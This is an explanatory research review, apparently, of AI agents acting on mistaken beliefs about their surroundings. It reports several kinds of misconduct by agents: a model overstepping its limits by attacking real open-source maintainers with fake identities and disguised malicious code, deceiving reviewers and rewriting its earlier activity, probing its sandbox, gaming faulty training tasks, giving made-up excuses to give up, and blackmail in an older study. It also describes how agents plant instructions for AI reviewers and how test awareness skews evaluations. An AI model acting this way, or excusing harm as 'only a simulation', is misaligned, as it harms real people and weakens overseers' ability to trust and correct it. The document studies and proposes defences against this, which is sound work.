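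The claim appears in the condensed summary that replaced the record partway through the run. The summary called the maintainers "personas", labelled an email service "sim", and misidentified one maintainer as an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude. From then on, the model worked from a description that looked like an established fact about its situation, although no operator had supplied it.

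The prompt may have encouraged this, since someone who enters a competition expects the organisers to have built the targets. The institute really had simulated the networks it assigned, but Mythos 5 applied that description to strangers' systems on the public internet as well. A false statement by the operator would have been a better excuse. This suggests that correcting operators' mistakes wouldn't be enough to prevent similar attacks.

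The institute did make a different mistake. In some runs, the task message prohibited the route that solved the exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The model had no authority to lift the ban, even though it was an error. An agent that finds its task impossible within the stated limits should report this, as the one-way rule and the consulting view both require. Agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where their instructions were correct, so the mistake doesn't explain all of their behaviour.

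### Sixteen corrections and a ban

To test whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues summarised its record up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the summary, so that "personas" became "people", and then added corrections at nine levels, from none to 16. They ran 25 replays at each level, letting the model continue for up to 50 turns with invented tool results.

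Besides whether the maintainer was real, the corrections covered several other facts: the account was older than the exercise, the model was on the live internet, the attack would have consequences for real people, the maintainers were not authorised targets, and the attack wouldn't lead to the hidden data anyway. An agent that believed all this had no reason, selfish or otherwise, to continue.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with the full set of corrections, counting those in which it only prepared an attack. Adding corrections did not reduce its rate of attack, but it did change its answers when the researchers asked about the attack instead of letting the model continue. About four corrections were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

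The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit ban prevented far more attacks than the 16 facts did, but a model that still attacks in about one in eight replays isn't safe to leave unsupervised with access to other people's systems.

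Two features of the set-up make these results less damning. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a real operator would normally put a ban in the system prompt or a user message, but here it was in the model's notes about its own work. The notes also contained a ranked list of next steps in the attack, so Mythos 5 was reading a plan and reasons against it in the same document. In one replay it noticed the contradiction. It should have resolved it in favour of the ban, but the researchers had partly created the conflict.

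Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven in the main comparison, that often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The other five were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

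The researchers also catalogued the bad arguments that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the exercise's theme, though it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 17%, it argued that a genuine competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that the competition had authorised the attack, which was the point in dispute.

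All the bad arguments the researchers found favoured a simulation. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As its attack went on, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from 25 of these replays, it judged that they counted against a link with the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only one.

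### Anthropic's assessment of the same incident

Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as the institute. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which was stronger language than it had used in September. Anthropic had been able to say then that its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, but that wasn't true of a model that had disguised its code and rewritten its earlier activity after being challenged.

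The disguise shows that Mythos 5 understood that a reviewer who knew the truth would refuse the code. It doesn't show whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person, because an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise would have just as much reason to deceive them.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as the publication of the malicious package. Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task this time, since it tried permitted methods first. In five of the eight other runs that Anthropic examined, the model also expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

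The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer ones behave better. XenoSpectrum's comparison of their reports also finds that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. This is consistent with the scope reminder's effect fading within a few turns, and it suggests that recognition matters most before an agent starts to attack. The two organisations differ over why newer models do better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models realised they were being tested.

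### What the gap shows about belief

People usually judge what someone believes from both words and conduct. If a man says the ice will hold but refuses to step on it, his friends will doubt that he believes it. By that standard, Mythos 5 didn't fully believe the maintainer was real, since it attacked as though nobody could be hurt. But it had clearly taken in the information, because it gave the right answer when asked, and did so more often as the corrections accumulated.

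The model may simply have given the expected answer. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person suggests what that answer is, and giving it has no consequences for the model. This probably explains some of the gap, because for several models the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the question. But it doesn't explain why the model's answers followed the evidence.

Alternatively, the model may have had the information but not used it. A direct question makes a model consider whether anyone will be hurt, but choosing which command to run next doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues found written reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model. They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

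Mythos 5 rarely stopped when Anthropic questioned it about harm it had just admitted was possible. If the model had only neglected the risk, a well-timed question should have been enough to stop it, so it seems also to have given the risk too little weight once it considered it. The scope reminder worked much better on the same model, probably because it was an instruction to stop and left nothing to argue about.

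This is a problem for the evidence view, which assumes that an agent with accurate beliefs will act on them. It also makes interviewing an agent a poor way to predict what it will do. If an operator had asked Mythos 5 shortly before the attack whether attacking the maintainer would be wrong, it could have correctly said yes.

### What replays can't settle

A replayed model starts with everything in the record up to the point where the replay begins, including any harm already done. The institute's replays began after Mythos 5 had tried once to get the maintainer to run malicious code, so they measured whether the model would abandon an attack, not whether it would start one. The institute's separate evaluation, with 100 simulated exercises, starts models before any attack. When researchers replay one model's record with another model, the second model also has to continue a plan it might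 never have chosen.

The added evidence also causes difficulty because it is false. Nobody in a replay is at risk, so a model that suspects this and attacks is right about the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main results because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the replays whether its tool results were simulated, but researchers can count only the suspicions a model writes down.

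Researchers also choose where to cut a record, and they naturally choose moments when something important happened, so the resulting rates describe those moments, not a whole run or a model's behaviour in ordinary work. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, such as the fall from 69% to 23% when Opus 4.7 saw a notice denying access.

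## Training agents to handle the conflict

Telling Mythos 5 more about its targets changed its answers more than its actions, so developers have to train agents to act differently as well as give them accurate prompts. Much of an agent's conduct on long tasks comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The practice tasks, or training environments, often use mock websites and invented companies so that a half-trained model doesn't practise on real ones.

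### When "this is simulated" is usually true

Suppose a training run includes 10,000 episodes in which it may be unclear whether the surroundings are real, and all of them are simulated. A model that examines the signs will score no better than one that always assumes a simulation, and it may score worse because checking takes time. Such training does not reward the model for learning to tell a real company from a fake one.

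Anthropic searched its training records and found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Most of these episodes came from tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some of the tasks were faulty, which made the intended solution unavailable, and the model responded by guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts or making up data. The model was right that the websites were fake, so judging the facts better wouldn't have restrained it.

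Training doesn't appear to have strengthened the habit. In the affected families of tasks, its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic also counted milder biased reasoning of every kind, in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against it. The rate of these episodes fell from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5 and stayed between 2.4% and 2.9% throughout the training of Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident.

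Despite these figures, simulated training may still cause models to excuse bad conduct as simulated. A steady rate means that training failed to remove the habit, wherever it came from, and the classifiers could count only the excuses that models wrote down. The rates are also a poor guide to later behaviour. Late in training, Opus 5 made this excuse more often than Mythos 5 did (0.21% against 0.14%), but it showed much less biased reasoning in Anthropic's later test scenarios.

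Developers can't easily balance the training by adding episodes in which "This is a simulation" is false, because any environment that is safe to practise in is a simulation. They can instead give credit only when the agent treats side effects as real, whatever it believes about its surroundings. They can also use claims that can be false within a simulation. In a simulated company, "this database is the staging copy" is false if the settings point to the company's live server, and an agent can learn to check the settings. That habit might not carry over to doubts about whether the whole environment is real.

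### Tasks that reward getting round a limit

A faulty task does harm because reinforcement learning compares attempts and strengthens the ones that score higher. For example, a model might try a task 64 times when the permitted route is broken. In 63 attempts it stops and reports the fault, which scores zero. In the remaining attempt it guesses an administrator's password and finishes the job, which scores one. Training then strengthens that attempt, even though it was the only one that broke a limit.

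Anthropic said in its August 2026 account that tasks a model can cheat at, or can't solve without cheating, cause a disproportionate share of misbehaviour. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. But some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

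To see what such faults can do, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a Claude model on 80 real Anthropic environments known to be open to cheating. In one simulated security exercise, they told the model that it had access to the real internet and that targets outside the exercise were out of scope. It attacked other organisations' systems even after describing them as real. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

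This is stronger causal evidence than the training records provide, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after training. It also shows that the damage doesn't depend on a false operator claim, since the prompt included both the facts and the limits. But the researchers deliberately chose faulty environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a small share of bad tasks does in an ordinary training run. Qi and colleagues call cheating in training a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents.

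Developers may be unable to fix every faulty task, so they have also tried changing what a model learns from them. Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and at the same point began to consider malicious goals and to sabotage research. When the researchers framed cheating as acceptable during training, the model could still learn to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to disregard limits in general. But it might learn to ignore the usual rules whenever it is told they are suspended, and a dishonest or mistaken operator can easily tell it that.

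### Blocking a solvable task

Anthropic's main remedy is to train models on tasks that have deliberately been made impossible. A developer starts with a task that the model can normally solve, so that failure won't simply reflect a lack of skill, and then adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. For example, a model that has to update a record might lose its permission to write to the table, while an administrator's password remains in a file it can read. The developer rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle, so using the password to complete the update would earn no reward.

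To measure the effect, Anthropic compared a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, with two models trained further from it. One was the released Mythos 5. The other was trained on more environments that teach limits, a category that includes blocked tasks. Anthropic tested all three in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, such as exercises in which the model could attack machines outside its permitted network. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, where 1 was best.

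| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| With more environments that teach limits | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Both models improved on the checkpoint, lowering the mean by 2.4 points with the extra environments and by 1.1 without them. The size of the difference is uncertain because it is based on 12 scenarios and a model's judgment. The released model's training also penalised needless questions, which may explain part of it.

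The direction of the result is still informative. Training on blocked tasks teaches a model to accept failure, but doesn't necessarily teach it to tell real systems from fake ones. Even so, the model with more of this training argued away fewer limits and fewer signs that its environment was real. This fits the earlier evidence that a drive to finish distorts how agents read their situation. An agent that gains nothing by continuing has less reason to look for an argument that continuing is allowed.

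Anthropic left these environments out of the released version because it worried about laziness, was unsure of the environments' quality, had little evidence that they would help, and couldn't predict their side effects. In its alignment tests, the version without them behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

Those tests were a poor basis for the decision. Employees can discover within a day that an agent gives up too easily or asks too many questions. They are much less likely to see it attack a stranger's system, which may happen only when the agent has an impossible task, an open connection and hours of unsupervised work. A developer who compares two versions through everyday use will therefore tend to prefer the more persistent one.

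### Training models whom to obey

Developers have kept improving the instruction-hierarchy training that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. The largest advance among recent data sets is OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), which consists of tasks that a short program can grade. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a blank for a lower-ranking message. During training, an attacking model fills the blank, tests the message on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. The model being trained earns a reward when the program confirms that it followed the high-ranking instruction.

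The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small, older model. Its average score for resisting conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The gains extended to kinds of attack absent from the training, including messages that imitate a system message and hand authority to the attacker. This matters for operator claims because an agent has to know which statements came from its operator before it can decide how far to believe them.

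Guo and colleagues also define exactly what the model should do in a conflict. Starting at the highest rank, let B be the set of responses still allowed and C the set that the next message's instructions would allow. The new set is

- B ∩ C, the responses allowed by both, if there are any
- B, unchanged, if there are none

A lower-ranking instruction can therefore rule out more responses, but it can't allow ones that a higher-ranking instruction has ruled out. The instruction "Do not access the internet" rules out every response that uses the connection. A claim such as "You have no internet access" doesn't rule out any responses, so the rule doesn't help an agent when a tool result shows that the claim is false.

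The training includes factual claims, but it teaches the model to accept them. To keep the model from refusing whenever it sees a password, the researchers included tasks in which the high-ranking message gives a password and says it is not confidential. The model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. This is sensible when nothing contradicts the message, but it rewards the model for believing a claim that lifts a restriction, and the tasks give it no practice at noticing when such a claim is wrong.

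Other recent methods deal with conflicting instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that starts with two instructions for processing a text, one from the system and one from the user, and runs a program for each to produce the response that follows it. The model then trains on the pair of responses. The paper also describes Hiera-Suite, which trains on system and user instructions that agree as well as ones that conflict, and FocalLoRA, which adjusts only the parts of a model that react to conflicting instructions.

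A model could also learn to reason about each source's authority before it answers, which should help it with conflicts that its training didn't cover. But a source's authority wouldn't establish whether a database is live.

The method behind *IH-Challenge* could be extended to such questions, because whoever builds an environment knows which server is live. For example, the operator's message could call a database a staging copy while the settings show that it is on the live server. A program could check whether the records were still there at the end and whether the agent had reported the discrepancy.

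### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Agents will meet false claims that no training set includes, so it matters whether training on some cases carries over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in scenarios where doing so could serve its goal. Before this training, the model's rate of misconduct was 22%.

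Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, but it still gave in 15% of the time. They then produced new examples using extra instructions that made the assistant discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 3%. The assistant declined in both sets, so the discussion of ethics and values accounted for most of the improvement over the first set.

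A third set worked as well with far less data. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a considered answer based on Claude's constitution. Finally, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely; without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment than models trained on close copies of the test scenarios.

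The same approach could cover operator claims. A user might write that their manager called a database a test copy, but orders from what look like real customers keep arriving, and the clean-up is due in an hour. A good answer would explain why the manager may be mistaken, what the user could check, and why deleting the wrong records is worse than missing the deadline. An agent that had learned those reasons might also apply them to claims about a network or a security target.

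Kutasov and colleagues didn't test false operator claims, but some of their findings are relevant. They suspect that the untrained model treated the scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. An agent that behaves well even when it thinks a situation is fictional is safer when it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

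The model is less certain to apply the lesson throughout a long task. The advice consisted of conversations and still improved the model's conduct when it used tools, which is encouraging. But a scenario built around one temptation differs greatly from a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspected that Mythos 5's alignment training held up better in its answers than in its attacks. Blocked tasks give a model practice in stopping, so it makes sense to combine them with training on reasons. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that explaining principles and demonstrating good conduct worked best together.

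### Agents that doubt too much

Each of these remedies can go too far. If every anomaly in training is a reason to stop, the simplest rule for an agent to learn is to stop at any anomaly. An agent that learned this rule would abandon a clean-up because a clock showed a date later than its training data, or refuse a legitimate security test because the target looked real.

Rewarding agents for accepting failure could encourage them to make up excuses for giving up, unless the grader can determine whether the task was possible. Developers have already seen related problems. In Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved a made-up excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports that the UK AI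 Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four models as coding assistants in an AI company, but that two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety research.

Rewarding agents for reporting doubts can backfire too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An agent that earned credit for every discrepancy it mentioned could learn to hide an important one among 20 trivial ones. The grader should reward a report only when there is something worth reporting, and penalise needless questions only when the operator's claim is true and nothing important is in doubt.

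It is safer to grade what the agent did and what it told the operator than to reward or penalise its written reasoning directly. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought because doing so could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

*IH-Challenge* is a useful precedent for preventing overcorrection. In its password tasks, the right response is to comply, even though the requests look like ones to refuse. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score on tasks of this kind rose from 79% to 100%, while its score on a separate test of needless refusal barely changed, from 91% to 90%. The model's answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

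A balanced training set for operator claims would similarly include cases that look alike but call for different conduct.

| What the operator says | What the agent finds | Conduct to reward |
|---|---|---|
| The database is a staging copy; delete old orders | New orders arrive, but the settings name the staging server and a log shows a replay | Delete the old orders |
| The database is a staging copy; delete old orders | New orders arrive, and the settings name the live server | Delete nothing and report it |
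| The database is live; delete nothing | Every customer is called "Test User" | Delete nothing and ask |
| The machine has no internet access | An outside page loads | Stay offline and report it |
| Attack only the named server | The server looks real, and its owner's written consent is on file | Attack that server and no other |
| Today's date is in 2027 | The machine's clock agrees | Carry on without comment |

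The proportion of false operator claims in training also matters. If half are false, an agent may learn to expect the same outside training. It would then start with a 50% estimate, instead of 2%, that a supposed staging database is live. Seeing a stream of orders that is ten times as likely in a live database would raise that estimate to 91%, instead of 17%.

A training set with 1,000 false claims needs 49,000 true ones to match the 2% figure. Ordinary tasks can supply most of those, since their prompts usually describe the environment correctly. But some true claims also need to come with suspicious details. If new orders appear in half of the live databases and in 5% of the staging copies, the agent will see them in 500 dangerous cases and 2,450 harmless ones. It would learn that the orders are a reason to check the settings, and that the operator is usually right.

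## Testing how agents handle the conflict

Any safe test of whether an agent will attack strangers has the same weakness as the replays. The strangers are fake, so an agent that decides it is in a simulation is right. The tester can't easily tell whether the agent is good at spotting simulations or assumes it is in one whenever that lets it continue, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is simulated. Models have written the same thing while attacking real people, and OpenAI has reported signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Claude models already have to meet this standard. The LessWrong writer cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Claude's constitution calls for Claude to behave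 the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Still, an agent that breaks into a fake company it was told to attack has done nothing wrong, so testers should count only acts that the agent's instructions didn't allow.

### Anthropic's scenarios

After the incidents, Anthropic added new scenarios to its audits, in which an auditor model simulates the environment. One scenario is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a realistic simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

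In a second scenario, the model's task is in software engineering, data engineering or server administration rather than security. It can't finish the task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5 was therefore reckless even when it hadn't been told to hack.

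In every harmful run of the capture-the-flag scenario, the model treated something about its situation as fake. Mythos 5 took the whole environment for a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached such conclusions less often and, when they did, were less likely to do severe harm. The second result is more reassuring because that restraint doesn't depend on the model judging its surroundings correctly.

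Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. Its auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions come up in real use. Details of the auditor's design may also affect how the models rank. The auditor can also reveal the test, for instance by writing messages from supposed humans that read like a language model's, which gives the tested model good reason to conclude that it is in a simulation.

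Even so, the new scenarios revealed a difference between models that the old tests had missed. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's conduct in its system card as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. But in the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8, which did so in 39% of runs. Anthropic had never before tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

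Anthropic based a third scenario on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model again had a task it couldn't complete honestly, but this time Anthropic told it that it was in a security evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. None of the eight released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The explicit rule may have helped, though the scenarios differ in other ways.

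### The UK institute's hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They automatically generated 100 descriptions of security exercises, each naming an in-scope target, and used Claude Opus 5 to simulate the environment. The tested model began with a condensed record of failed attempts to solve the exercise, because a similar record had contributed to the institute's own incident.

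The researchers tracked how far each model went against outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source projects. They used five stages, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some held back. The last column of the table gives the rates from Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario for comparison.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Main reason for holding back (UK AISI) | Did severe harm (Anthropic) |
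|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Not tested |

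Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it thought an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might get past those obstacles, and the researchers think this may partly explain why OpenAI's later models attacked more. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

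Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look almost harmless in the institute's test and fairly dangerous in Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of act. Anthropic classed a run as severely harmful for a fake identity alone, whereas the institute's figure covers only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's exercise also had no permitted solution. Because two reasonable tests gave such different results, none of these percentages can be used to estimate how often an agent will attack somebody in real use.

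The comparison between models is more reliable, since Mythos 5 was the worst by a wide margin in both tests. But the newer models' advantage is mostly over Mythos 5. The older Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 21% and 22% of Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs, less often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. In the sandbox scenario, the two older models did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, trying to cross the boundary in 56% and 48% of runs.

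### Why the newer models did better

A model that realises during a test that its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly than it would in real life, in which case the test will overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues call this realisation simulation awareness. A model may also realise that someone is examining its conduct, which is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It may then behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

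Anthropic hypothesizes that much of the newer models' improvement comes from better training, with faulty environments repaired or removed and more practice at accepting limits.

The UK institute isn't convinced that training explains the improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that assesses its conduct rather than its hacking skill, in only 2% of the runs the researchers analysed for this. The newer Claude models raised it much more often. This suspicion generally led models not to attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

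How much Mythos 5 suspected at the time is uncertain. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, as Anthropic had already found in other tests of the model. But the question may also have given it the idea. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked four models to say whether they were in a test or in real use, and found that models took the request itself as a sign of a test. Souly and colleagues therefore have good reason to examine a model's ability to tell tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so.

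The distinction matters because two different models can get the same score. Suppose one model attacks in 4% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. Another suspects a test in 90% of test runs. It never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks 40% of the time when it doesn't. Both models attack in 4% of test runs, but in real use, if nothing makes the second model suspicious, it will attack ten times as often as the first.

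Changing what the model has been told about the test can help separate them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This lowered Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it does show that one sentence from the operator can change a test result. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the traps peralice built, but then cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws.

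In its automated audits, Anthropic looks for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

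Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic's checkpoint comparison is good evidence for training because the two models started from the same point, and the one with more practice at accepting limits showed less biased reasoning. However, Anthropic scored them in simulated scenarios, and training on tasks with a built-in obstacle might teach a model to recognise such tasks as tests. Anthropic could run the same comparison with and without a line like peralice's. If the model with more practice still showed less biased reasoning in both conditions, suspicion would be a less likely explanation.

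### When Claude Opus 4 thought it was real

An older result seems to contradict the 2026 incidents. In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues had models handle a company's email. The model learned that it faced shutdown and that an executive was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The commentary *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 55% of the time when it said it thought the deployment was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. In the 2026 incidents, models behaved worst when they said their surroundings were simulated.

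The conflict mostly disappears once we distinguish what the model thought was fake from what it thought was being tested. Opus 4 had no instructions to blackmail anyone, so if it recognised a test, the test was probably of whether it would, which gave it a reason to behave. A model in a capture-the-flag exercise already knows that it is being tested, but on its hacking skill. If it decides that the other companies on the network are fake, it can conclude that attacking them would harm no one, but it has no new reason to think that anyone is testing its restraint. The institute found that models tend to hold back in these exercises too if they suspect that their restraint is being tested.

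The 2025 figures also don't establish that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because the researchers compared runs by what the model said. Another factor, such as how seriously the model took the threat of shutdown, could have affected both what it said and what it did. A more direct test is to tell the model that the situation is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports such a test in the same blackmail scenario, using a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model. Without being told this, the model committed blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When told that the mailbox was a live corporate account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared.

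These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The model had seldom suspected a test to begin with, mentioning one in only 5 of 120 runs in a related experiment, so there was little suspicion for the statement to reduce. The result doesn't refute the finding about Opus 4, but it does show that an operator can't count on making a test realistic just by saying that it is.

Opus 4 is also long out of date. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that later Claude models had improved consistently on this kind of misconduct, although Anthropic still considered the problem unsolved.

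### What instruction-hierarchy benchmarks measure

Researchers have built many tests of whether models respect a ranking of instructions, but these don't cover operator claims. *IHEval* (2025) ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, earlier conversation and tool outputs, and checks whether a model follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark with a useful control, which measures how well a model does a task with only the higher-ranking instruction before adding a contradictory lower-ranking one. The drop in performance shows how much harm the conflict did. The benchmark also varies the language of each instruction.

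*IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates conflicts between the system and the user from conflicts between the user and tool results. Models that resist a user's attempts to override the system may still follow an instruction planted in a tool result. This matters for agents because they read far more text from tools than from people.

All three benchmarks score which instruction a model follows. None tests what an agent does when a tool contradicts an operator's statement of fact, so an agent could get a perfect score and still follow an instruction to delete a live database because its operator called it a copy. Anthropic's scenarios and the institute's come closer, since they involve real doubts about the agent's situation, but they don't compare operators who are right with operators who are wrong.

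### A proposed test

A better test could combine features of the existing ones. What follows is a proposal, and the numbers in it are for illustration.

The test would take place in a simulated organisation, where the test's designers decide which operator claims are true. Suppose a clinic's operator tells an agent that the mail system delivers only to a test inbox, and orders it to send 500 appointment cancellations to try out a new template. The agent can read the mail server's settings, which show where messages go. It may also find a comment planted by a stranger in a shared file. The designers can make the operator's claim true or false and the evidence genuine or planted, which gives four cases.

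| Operator's claim | Evidence | Right conduct |
|---|---|---|
| True | Genuine: the recipients have realistic names, but the settings direct everything to the test inbox | Send the messages |
| True | Planted: a comment says patients are receiving the messages, but the settings direct everything to the test inbox | Check the settings, then send |
| False | Genuine: the settings direct messages to patients | Send nothing and report it |
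| False | Planted: a comment says delivery to patients is switched off, but the settings direct messages to patients | Send nothing and report it |

An agent that always trusts its operator fails the two cases with a false claim. An agent that believes every comment it finds fails the two with planted evidence, and one that stops whenever something looks odd fails the two with a true claim. Only an agent that looks for evidence a stranger couldn't easily fake will get all four cases right.

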